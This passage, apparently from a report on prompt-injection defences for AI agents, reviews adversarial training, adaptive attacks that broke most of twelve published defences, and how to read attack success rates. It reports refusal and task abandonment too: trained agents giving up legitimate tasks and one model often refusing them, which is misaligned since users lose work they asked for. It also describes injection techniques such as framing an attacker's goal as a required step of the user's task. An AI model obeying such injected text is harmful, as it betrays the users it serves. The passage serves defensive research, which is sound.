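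In runs on Llama 3.1 8B with identical data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the undesired responses to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. These figures do not translate directly into an attack success rate, because they cover only the exact responses in the dataset and a model could supply the anagram in other words.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, minimising SecPO's loss amounts to rewarding secure responses while staying close to the ideal model. Their proof assumes that preferences between responses follow a particular statistical model. They acknowledge that they have not shown this for their own examples, so the case for SecPO depends on its test results.

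### Training on attacks that a search has found

Meta-SecAlign is trained on injections built from a fixed template, but a real attacker can try many wordings. The model resists static attacks well, but recent adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text to beat the particular defence, succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Adversarial training is meant to close this gap by training a model on attacks found by a search program.

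Google DeepMind used adversarial training to develop Gemini 2.5. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information. They attacked the model in these conversations with several search programs, and used the successful injections to generate thousands more. For each injection, they produced a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept the response only if the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini on the injected conversations paired with these responses, and also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a score for each.

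The training examples included attacks that misused an email function, but none that misused a function for creating calendar events. Shi and colleagues later attacked Gemini 2.5 through both functions to extract a passport number, and compared the success rates with those for Gemini 2.0:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
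| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The new model almost completely resisted Beam Search, which adds random-looking strings of tokens. TAP and Actor-Critic, which generate attacks in ordinary language, remained much more effective. TAP's success rate roughly halved for the email function but hardly changed for the calendar function. Shi and colleagues think the gains against ordinary-language attacks were smaller partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable. Like Debenedetti and colleagues, they had found that more capable models can be easier to attack. The two versions also differ in ways other than this training, so the table cannot isolate its effect.

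Shi and colleagues also tried 1,799 prompts with injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0, all using tools absent from the training. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped testing there. They ran all these tests on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

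Chen and colleagues attacked their model throughout its training. For each training example, one language model proposed eight wordings of the injection in each of 30 rounds. The model in training responded to each wording, and another language model scored how far the response followed the injection. The highest-scoring of the 240 attempts went into the training example. In the prime-number example, the winning text presented the anagram as a validation step that the agent had to complete after writing the code. The process took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 7 hours on eight processors.

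They tested both models with three adaptive attacks that the training had not used, on 1,024 examples from SEP, a benchmark of simple instruction-following tasks. Genetic and TAP could make up to 800 attempts per example, while PISmith, which trains a language model to write injections, could make 10. An example counts as hijacked if any attempt succeeds. ASR@800 is the attack success rate with 800 attempts allowed.

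| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | Search-found attacks added | SecPO loss added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes matter. The saved injections came from attacks on Llama, and training on them with the old loss only partly protected Qwen against Genetic and TAP. Much of Qwen's protection against those two attacks came from the new loss.

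The AgentDojo results are more relevant to an email assistant, because the model has to use tools over several steps. The test used 80 pairs of user tasks and attackers' goals. Genetic hijacked undefended Qwen3.6-27B on 65 of them (an ASR@800 of 81.3%), the version trained with Meta-SecAlign on 63 (78.8%) and the version trained with SecPO on 7 (8.8%). Chen and colleagues trained both defended versions from the same base model and ran both with a prompt that repeats the user's request, so the difference between them comes from the training. With only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval for SecPO's result is 3.6% to 17.2%.

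Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could be hijacked in 9 of the 80 cases (11.3%). They describe their model as matching its security, which is fair given the two-case difference. But GPT-5.5 used reasoning and, according to them, several proprietary defences, so the result is weak evidence of how the two training methods compare.

SecPO's protection carried over to situations outside its training. The training examples contained no agent tasks or images, yet an adaptive attack that writes instructions on images failed against it in every case, with up to 1,600 attempts. The same attack succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign. This difference would be hard to explain if the SecPO model had only memorised suspicious phrases.

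Chen and colleagues say their work weakens the claim that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure", and they point out that sandboxes fail too. Their results do weaken the idea that a trained model must be easy to hijack, but they don't provide the guarantee that a security control needs. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may defeat the model, and they caution against assuming that any single defence addresses every threat. They also assume that the agent receives correct labels for trusted and untrusted text, and they ran their main tests without model reasoning.

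### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

Searching for attacks helps less if the search keeps finding the same ones. In a comparison by He and colleagues, PISmith and RL-Hammer, two programs that use reinforcement learning to write injections, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

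He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of test cases, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. Help Net Security reports the counts as 19 and 11 out of 40. He and colleagues had picked cases in which simple attacks already worked on the undefended model, so neither figure estimates the risk in ordinary use.

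The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded good behaviour. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but the results differed by only one or two cases in all but the original comparison. The experiment shows that a larger collection does not always give a stronger defence, but it is too small to show that larger collections usually give weaker ones.

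He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. A program that earns a reward for every successful injection can keep earning it with one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. PISmith and RL-Hammer both try to encourage variety, but they measure it in the text rather than in the underlying trick. RL-Hammer satisfied its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

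To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each injection, then condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. Another language model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 as its collection grew, and PISmith's soon stopped improving. This fits the explanation, but nobody has checked the grades against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

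The paper's own method, also called PIPETTE, gives the attacking program a bonus when a successful injection uses a strategy that is not in the dictionary. The strategy is then added, so repeating it earns almost no further bonus. On Qwen3-4B, the program succeeded on 70.54% of the practice tasks, slightly more than PISmith, and its collection of injections gave the strongest defence in all four comparisons. That collection was also larger than either rival's, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

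The full method also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. After this training, adaptive attacks hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 cases across three models. For Qwen3.6-27B, the Genetic attack's success rate fell from 70% to 5%, or two of the 40 cases.

That looks better than SecPO's 8.8% on the same base model, but He and colleagues used a weaker attacker. They allowed about 250 attempts per case and used a four-billion-parameter language model to write the injections, while Chen and colleagues allowed 800 attempts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

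### Why some attacks still work

Each training step makes a particular response less likely after a particular injected input. Because the model uses the same parameters for every input, the step also changes its responses to other texts, especially those it represents similarly. Training against injections in anagram tasks can therefore help the model resist injections when it works on a tax return.

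Nobody can predict how far the protection extends. SecPO's training on text also protected against attacks in images, but after Gemini was trained on a range of tools, the TAP attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar function. Shi and colleagues call it intractable to list every possible attack, so they do not claim that the trained model is truly robust. A search program finds stronger examples than a template provides, but an experiment by He and colleagues suggests that these examples can be much less varied than their number implies.

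Chen and colleagues examined attacks that still worked against SecPO: the 7 in AgentDojo and 140 more in DTaP, a larger benchmark of agent tasks. Many were subtle, presenting the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. A README file claimed that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a helper program using MD5, a weak hashing method. The agent repaired the environment and also wrote and ran the program.

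The anagram example in the training data uses the same trick, so training on the trick had not eliminated it. In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent also completed the user's task, which would make the attack harder for the user to notice.

Injections that resemble the user's request are also harder to resist. In 481 DTaP cases, the attacker wanted to alter something central to the task, such as the diagnosis in a medical consultation. These attacks succeeded against SecPO 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% across the whole benchmark. A similar attack on the email assistant is a message that tries to change how the assistant summarizes that message.

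Chen and colleagues expect some future attacks to contain no instructions. For example, a false bug report could lead an agent to install an attacker's package because that seems to be the fix. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data does not address these attacks, since the agent is supposed to use the facts it finds there. An email assistant that pays invoices would have the same problem with a false account number.

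### When caution makes an agent abandon its task

An agent can avoid being hijacked by giving up whenever something looks suspicious, and training can push it in that direction. He and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo's tasks that two models completed with no attack present. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection reduced Qwen3-4B's score from 61.86% to 49.48% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 40.21% to 15.46%. Reinforcement learning on the same collection did less damage but still reduced Llama's score to 29.90%.

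He and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss comes from the reward in reinforcement learning. An attacked run receives

reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the injected task. Otherwise each is 0. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through the user's task scores 0, exactly like an agent that obeys the attacker. The score does not indicate which of these mistakes the agent made, or at what point.

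PIPETTE therefore adds a score for each token in the agent's output. The score is higher for tokens that are more likely when an extra prompt tells the agent to ignore the injection than when it tells the agent to obey it. This is possible only during training, when the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. With this addition, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of the tasks without an attack and Llama completed 41.24%, both slightly more than before any training. The larger Qwen3.6-27B lost some utility under attack, completing 90.0% of the users' tasks with Genetic running, down from 97.5%.

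Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss of utility across nine benchmarks after SecPO training. On the six that cover general instructions, science and mathematics, Qwen3.6-27B's average score went from 88.9% to 89.1%. Its score also stayed at 71.7% on AgentDyn, where agents must revise their plans in response to what they read. But AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, and the confidence interval for that score runs from 58.6% to 82.5%, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

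General benchmarks can also miss damage that appears when a model works as an agent. Meta-SecAlign's training left Llama 3.1 8B's average on the same six benchmarks almost unchanged. But when He and colleagues ran the released Meta-SecAlign version of that model on AgentDojo without attacks, it completed 29.90% of the tasks, compared with 40.21% for the undefended model. Shi and colleagues support their claim about Gemini's utility partly with its score on LMArena, a public leaderboard for chat models, and that score doesn't show whether training made Gemini worse as an agent.

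### What AI companies published in 2026

He and colleagues say that companies commonly pair automated attacks with adversarial training, and cite Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The Microsoft source is a 2026 report on its model MAI-Thinking-1. But Chen and colleagues say the full-scale recipes for training against prompt injection remain proprietary. They mention one partial release, IH-Challenge, a 2026 dataset for training models to follow an instruction hierarchy.

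Outsiders can still test the finished models. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 had an ASR@800 of 11.3%, compared with 86% for the earlier GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues took the GPT-5.2 figure from previous work. The two models ran with different reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5's other defences may have helped, so training may not account for the whole improvement. Progress has been uneven across companies, with the same attack succeeding in 90% of cases against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

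In Chen and colleagues' tests on DTaP, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.2%, but it completed only 58.2% of users' tasks during the attacks, compared with 71.2% for GPT-5.5 and 74.5% for the SecPO model. On AgentDyn without attacks, Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues inspected the failures and found that Opus often refused legitimate tasks. They cite these refusals as evidence that prompt injection is not solved, despite the substantial progress that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report in recent posts.

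## Reading and testing a reported attack success rate

Tests published in 2026 give Claude Opus 5 attack success rates from 0% to 19.2%, including Chen and colleagues' 2.2% on DTaP. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack in 129 scenarios when it tested the model as a browser agent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The 19.2% comes from a benchmark that allowed three attempts and counted mistakes that most other benchmarks ignore.

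These results do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Before applying any of them to a system of their own, readers need answers to six questions:

1. Did the attacker use fixed texts, or revise them against this particular defence?
2. How many attempts did the attacker have, and is the rate a share of attempts or of cases?
3. What did the attacker know about the defence, and what could the attacker see after each attempt?
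4. What did the user ask the agent to do, and what did the attacker want instead?
5. Which model did the defence protect, and which other safeguards were running?
6. What counted as a success, and who or what decided?

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much better attackers do when they adapt to a defence instead of using a static attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks.

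Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. The researchers ran this loop with four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to estimate which tokens to replace. The researchers consider these attacks unreliable against language models and used one only against RPO.
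- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- Search keeps a pool of promising texts and has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write variations on them. Another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per case.
- People wrote attacks by hand in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

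The automated attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the 12 defences:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt by source | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
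| StruQ | Trains the model against injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 95% |

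The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four detectors are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON's is for Llama 3.3 70B.

The Meta-SecAlign paper reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attack, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with their own static attack. Their adaptive search succeeded in 96% of cases. They conclude that the training provides essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker, which is fair if the attacker has 800 queries. But the training did slow the search down. The median successful search took 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B, the model Meta-SecAlign was made from, and 37 against Meta-SecAlign. That difference could matter to an attacker who has to send a separate email for each attempt.

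The researchers had seen the same pattern in image recognition. Training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect models against new ones. Only training that kept searching for attacks gave meaningful robustness, and that robustness was limited to the kinds of attack in the search. SecPO and PIPETTE both train on attacks found by a search, so Meta-SecAlign's 96% is weak evidence of how they would perform.

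Detectors also failed against most adaptive attacks. The search had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score, which an operator does not have to reveal. PIGuard did best, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39.18% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 74.23%. Many successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a routine office procedure, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag much ordinary mail. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

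Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information that the attacker is assumed to lack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Given a full description of the defence, the search found injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. A rate measured against an uninformed attacker may therefore rise once attackers read about the defence.

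### What the human contest measured

Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat all 40 of the contest's challenges, which were based on AgentDojo. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each scenario while the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So the contest shows that a crowd of motivated people can find attacks that an automated search misses, but it doesn't show that a typical attacker can.

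The contest's success rates also depended heavily on what the researchers counted. When GPT-5 Mini ran with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model's reasoning setting. But at least one submission succeeded in every scenario, so the defence failed when counted by scenario. The researchers warn that inexperienced participants, or people sending the same text repeatedly, may account for most submissions. Some of the submission rates appear as 0.0%, which is hard to reconcile with a success in every scenario unless the figures were rounded.

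Submission rates are also a poor way to compare defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting and 28.8% succeeded with no defence. This is weak evidence that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack, because the two groups of submissions may have come from people with different skills.

### The limits of the 90% result

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search received the agent's outputs after every attempt. The stranger who emails the assistant would usually get much less feedback. If the tax return didn't arrive, the stranger would not know whether the model had ignored the instruction, a detector had removed it or the user had never asked for a summary.

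The researchers also warn against using their results to rank defences. They generally kept the benchmark that each defence's developers had used, so the attack success rates of 100% for StruQ and 96% for Meta-SecAlign come from different tasks. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model output a chosen phrase, whereas an attack on Meta-SecAlign had to make the model misuse tools.

The success rate also depends heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% against Spotlighting, 49% against PIGuard and 81% against Protect AI. The researchers expect a larger budget would produce high rates against GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

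AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A company could therefore put a useless detector in front of the model and truthfully report a static attack success rate of 0%. To show what a defence contributes, a test has to include the same model without it.

The researchers mostly tested defences one at a time, but they also combined Meta-SecAlign with each of seven others. The search succeeded in 99% of cases when they added Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching and in 64% when they added PIGuard. With PIGuard, the median successful search took 93 queries. Adding a detector such as PIGuard to a trained model can therefore make attacks harder, but in this case it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 73.20% to 38.14%.

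All these combinations consist of statistical mitigations. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. Their results are strong evidence against trusting a near-zero attack success rate from a static test, but they do not show that every defence fails.

### An attacker who sees only successes

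*AutoDojo*, published in June 2026, tests ten defences against a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only which attacks succeed. These limits are realistic for someone trying to redirect payments, who can count the money that arrives but can't inspect the failed attempts. The attacker also has to plant one text that works whatever the user asks, because a stranger rarely knows the request in advance.

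For each attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews the most successful texts so far, guesses what kind of defence is blocking the others and writes a new text. It does this for six rounds. The benchmark tests each text on several user requests, so the six rounds involve more than six runs of the agent.

Even this small budget undermined some good static results. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard's attack success rate rose from 0.0% under the static attack to 28.0%. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, another defence that removes suspicious text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's rate rose only to 4.6%.

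Across the two studies, adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded at rates of 4.6%, 28.0%, 49% and 71%. The rates differ because the tests used different attackers, different models behind the detector and different tasks. None of them is a general attack success rate for PIGuard, so someone who wants to use it should look for the test that most resembles their own system.

Progent limits the agent's tool calls to those allowed by a policy derived from the user's request. Of the five defences that had kept the static attack's success rate near zero on GPT-4o-mini, it was the only one that the adaptive attack did not weaken. With Progent, the adaptive attack's success rate was 7.7%, compared with 52.4% for an agent with no defence. Progent reduced the agents' utility by at most 7 percentage points.

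Enforcing a policy outside the model still left an attack success rate of 7.7%, or about one case in 13. CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from, was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility more than any other defence on four of the five models.

The adaptive attack in *AutoDojo* sometimes did worse than the static one, especially against weak defences. This happened because the benchmark requires the final text to differ from all the texts it started with, even if one of those worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text succeeded most often, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide.

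### How the user's request changes the rate

The developers of *AutoDojo* also sorted the user's requests by how much they leave to untrusted content. The email assistant could receive requests of all three kinds:

- The user asks it to send a particular file to a particular address. The request specifies both the action and its details.
- The user asks it to pay the invoice in a message. The request specifies the action, but the amount and the recipient come from the message.
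- The user asks it to deal with whatever the morning's mail requires. The mail determines the action itself.

Attacks succeed most often when the content determines the action. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the static attack worked in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of request. With PIGuard, the adaptive attack still worked in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything.

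When a user asks the assistant to carry out the requests in their email, a malicious request can look like any other. It does not need to tell the model to abandon its task, and it does not need any of the phrases that a detector has learned to recognise.

Three defences that constrain the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. For many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read information. This protects the user but can also prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted. On GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT reduced utility by 18 percentage points when there were no attacks.

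A benchmark's average attack success rate depends on its mix of requests. Two companies could use the same model and the same detector and face very different risks if one company's users give precise instructions and the other's ask the model to handle their whole inbox.

### Attacks that leave most of the answer intact

The attacker's goal also matters. Benchmarks often use goals that have nothing to do with the user's request, such as advertising a product or displaying a false error message. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks whose goals resemble a legitimate result, which they call near-target prompt injection. For example, an attacker might want the email assistant to summarize an invoice accurately except for one date.

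The NTBench benchmark starts from a correct response to each task. A language model proposes altered versions and writes instructions intended to produce them. Some altered responses contain an error, while others are harmful. For example, a harmful response may answer the question correctly but also disclose a private phone number. Other language models and human reviewers check that the altered responses are wrong or harmful.

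The researchers tested seven models on question answering, summarisation and similar language tasks. Every model received the same three injections for each case, with no adaptation and no additional defence. A case counts as hijacked if any of the three works and the same mistake does not appear without an attack. The fixed goals in this table come from existing benchmarks:

| Model | Fixed goals | Incorrect near-target goals | Harmful near-target goals |
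|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost immune to the fixed goals, yet in a third of cases it followed at least one injection that asked for an error. Meta-SecAlign's result is similar to Chen and colleagues' finding that SecPO was also weaker against attacks on something central to the user's task. The models' ranking changes too. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best against incorrect goals, but Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Gemini against harmful ones.

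The difference also appeared when the models used tools. In AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 2.3% for fixed goals and 32.4% for incorrect near-target goals, while Claude Opus 5's rates were 1.5% and 7.5%. But some of the gap may come from the success criteria, which differed here between the two kinds of attack. A fixed goal counted as a success only if the simulated accounts showed the intended effect, whereas a near-target goal could count as soon as the model made the specified tool call.

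For the language tasks, another model classified each attack as successful or unsuccessful. Its classifications matched the majority verdict of three human experts in 91% to 93% of the records they checked. The experts also agreed that 91.3% of a sample of the incorrect goals really were incorrect. Errors of this size could shift the rates somewhat, but they are too small to explain an increase from 0.4% to 33.0%.

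A near-target success can be trivial, such as increasing a payment from 50 to 51 in one of the banking examples. Gong and colleagues do not claim that their method helps an attacker who already has a particular goal, such as obtaining a tax return. Their benchmark is most relevant to systems whose output people rely on without checking. If the email assistant only writes summaries, a wrong deadline may be among the worst things an attacker can achieve, and a test that checks only for stolen files would miss it.

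### From one attempt to many

Some companies report how often a single attempt succeeds, but attackers can try again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk. The 1% figure alone is not enough to calculate the risk over many attempts.

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the result of one attempt does not affect the next. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

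1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this gives 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

Now suppose that attacks on 2% of tasks succeed half the time, and attacks on the other 98% never succeed. The average for a single attempt is again 1%. But for a task chosen at random, the probability of at least one success after k attempts is

0.02 × (1 − 0.5^k)

which can never exceed 2%:

| Attempts per task | Every task equally vulnerable | 2% of tasks vulnerable |
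|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |

Most later attempts on the second system are wasted, because the vulnerable tasks have usually failed within the first few attempts and the others never fail.

The second system is not necessarily safer for a particular user. If summarising mail is one of the vulnerable tasks, and a user asks for a summary every morning, the first malicious email has a 50% chance of working. Both the 1% average and the 2% figure after 100 attempts would badly understate that user's risk.

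Real models fall between these two extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes that all cases are equally vulnerable and that attempts are independent, gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate rose more slowly, probably because some cases were much harder to attack than others.

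The results from Gong and colleagues show the same pattern. Individual injections with incorrect goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 15.9% of the time in the language tasks. The formula gives 40.5% for three attempts, but the measured rate was 33.0%. The measured rate was below the formula's prediction for all seven models, as one would expect when cases differ in difficulty.

An adaptive attacker can do better than the formula predicts because it learns from earlier attempts. When Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against Data Sentinel, the attacking model failed almost completely at first, then improved sharply after it found a few texts that partly worked. An attacker like this could start with a 1% success rate and have a considerably higher than 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

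A single-attempt success rate does not determine the risk, because an attacker can try repeatedly against one user or spread attempts across many. A more useful report would give the rate for several different numbers of attempts and break it down by task. The reader would still have to judge how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed.

### What companies report about their own models

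The table below gives reported attack success rates for recent models, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. "Unclear" means the published account does not make clear whether safeguards were on. Where an entry is "not found", the company may still have published the information.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
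| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | Unclear | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | Unclear | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 16.5% |
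| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 20.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Unclear | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not found | | | |
| Gemini 4 | Not found | | | |

The table also has no results from government testers, such as the agent-hijacking evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

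The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with it. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

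The safeguards reduced the attack success rate in computer use after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The 57.1% rate is relevant to someone using the model with those safeguards, and the 78.6% rate to a developer who builds a product without them.

The results for Claude Opus 5 are much better. Anthropic reports that, in its agent safety tests, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, a tenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark comes from an outside firm, but the comparison comes from Anthropic's system card for its own model. The rate could also rise considerably if an attacker made more than 15 attempts, since Opus 4.5's rate on a Gray Swan benchmark nearly doubled between ten attempts and 100.

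Another system card from Anthropic lists external red teaming, in which outside specialists try to break a model, and a live bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses. Like the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, both can reveal attacks that an automated search misses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks resisted rather than the share that succeeded. Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of the queries in OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate was therefore 0.21%, almost identical to the 0.2% for Opus 5 with one attempt. But the two numbers come from different tests with different attackers, so they don't show that the models are equally secure.

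Astra's rate is an average over queries, so it does not show whether the successes were spread evenly or concentrated in a few cases. If every query were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with 100 queries would have a 19% chance of at least one success. If the successes came from a few weak cases, that chance could be far lower, but those cases would be very easy to attack.

OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used evaluations based on GPT-Red to measure its resistance to injection. Good results show that the training achieved its immediate purpose, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods. Google DeepMind, for example, found that Gemini 2.5 resisted familiar attacks much better than new ones. The system card reports external tests by Gray Swan separately. OpenAI has also dropped two of its older injection tests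 because recent models do too well on them for the results to distinguish between models.

A test can also record no successful attacks when the true success rate is above zero. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence. But this limit does not apply to attackers who look for scenarios the test left out.

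## Adding prompt markings, detectors and second models

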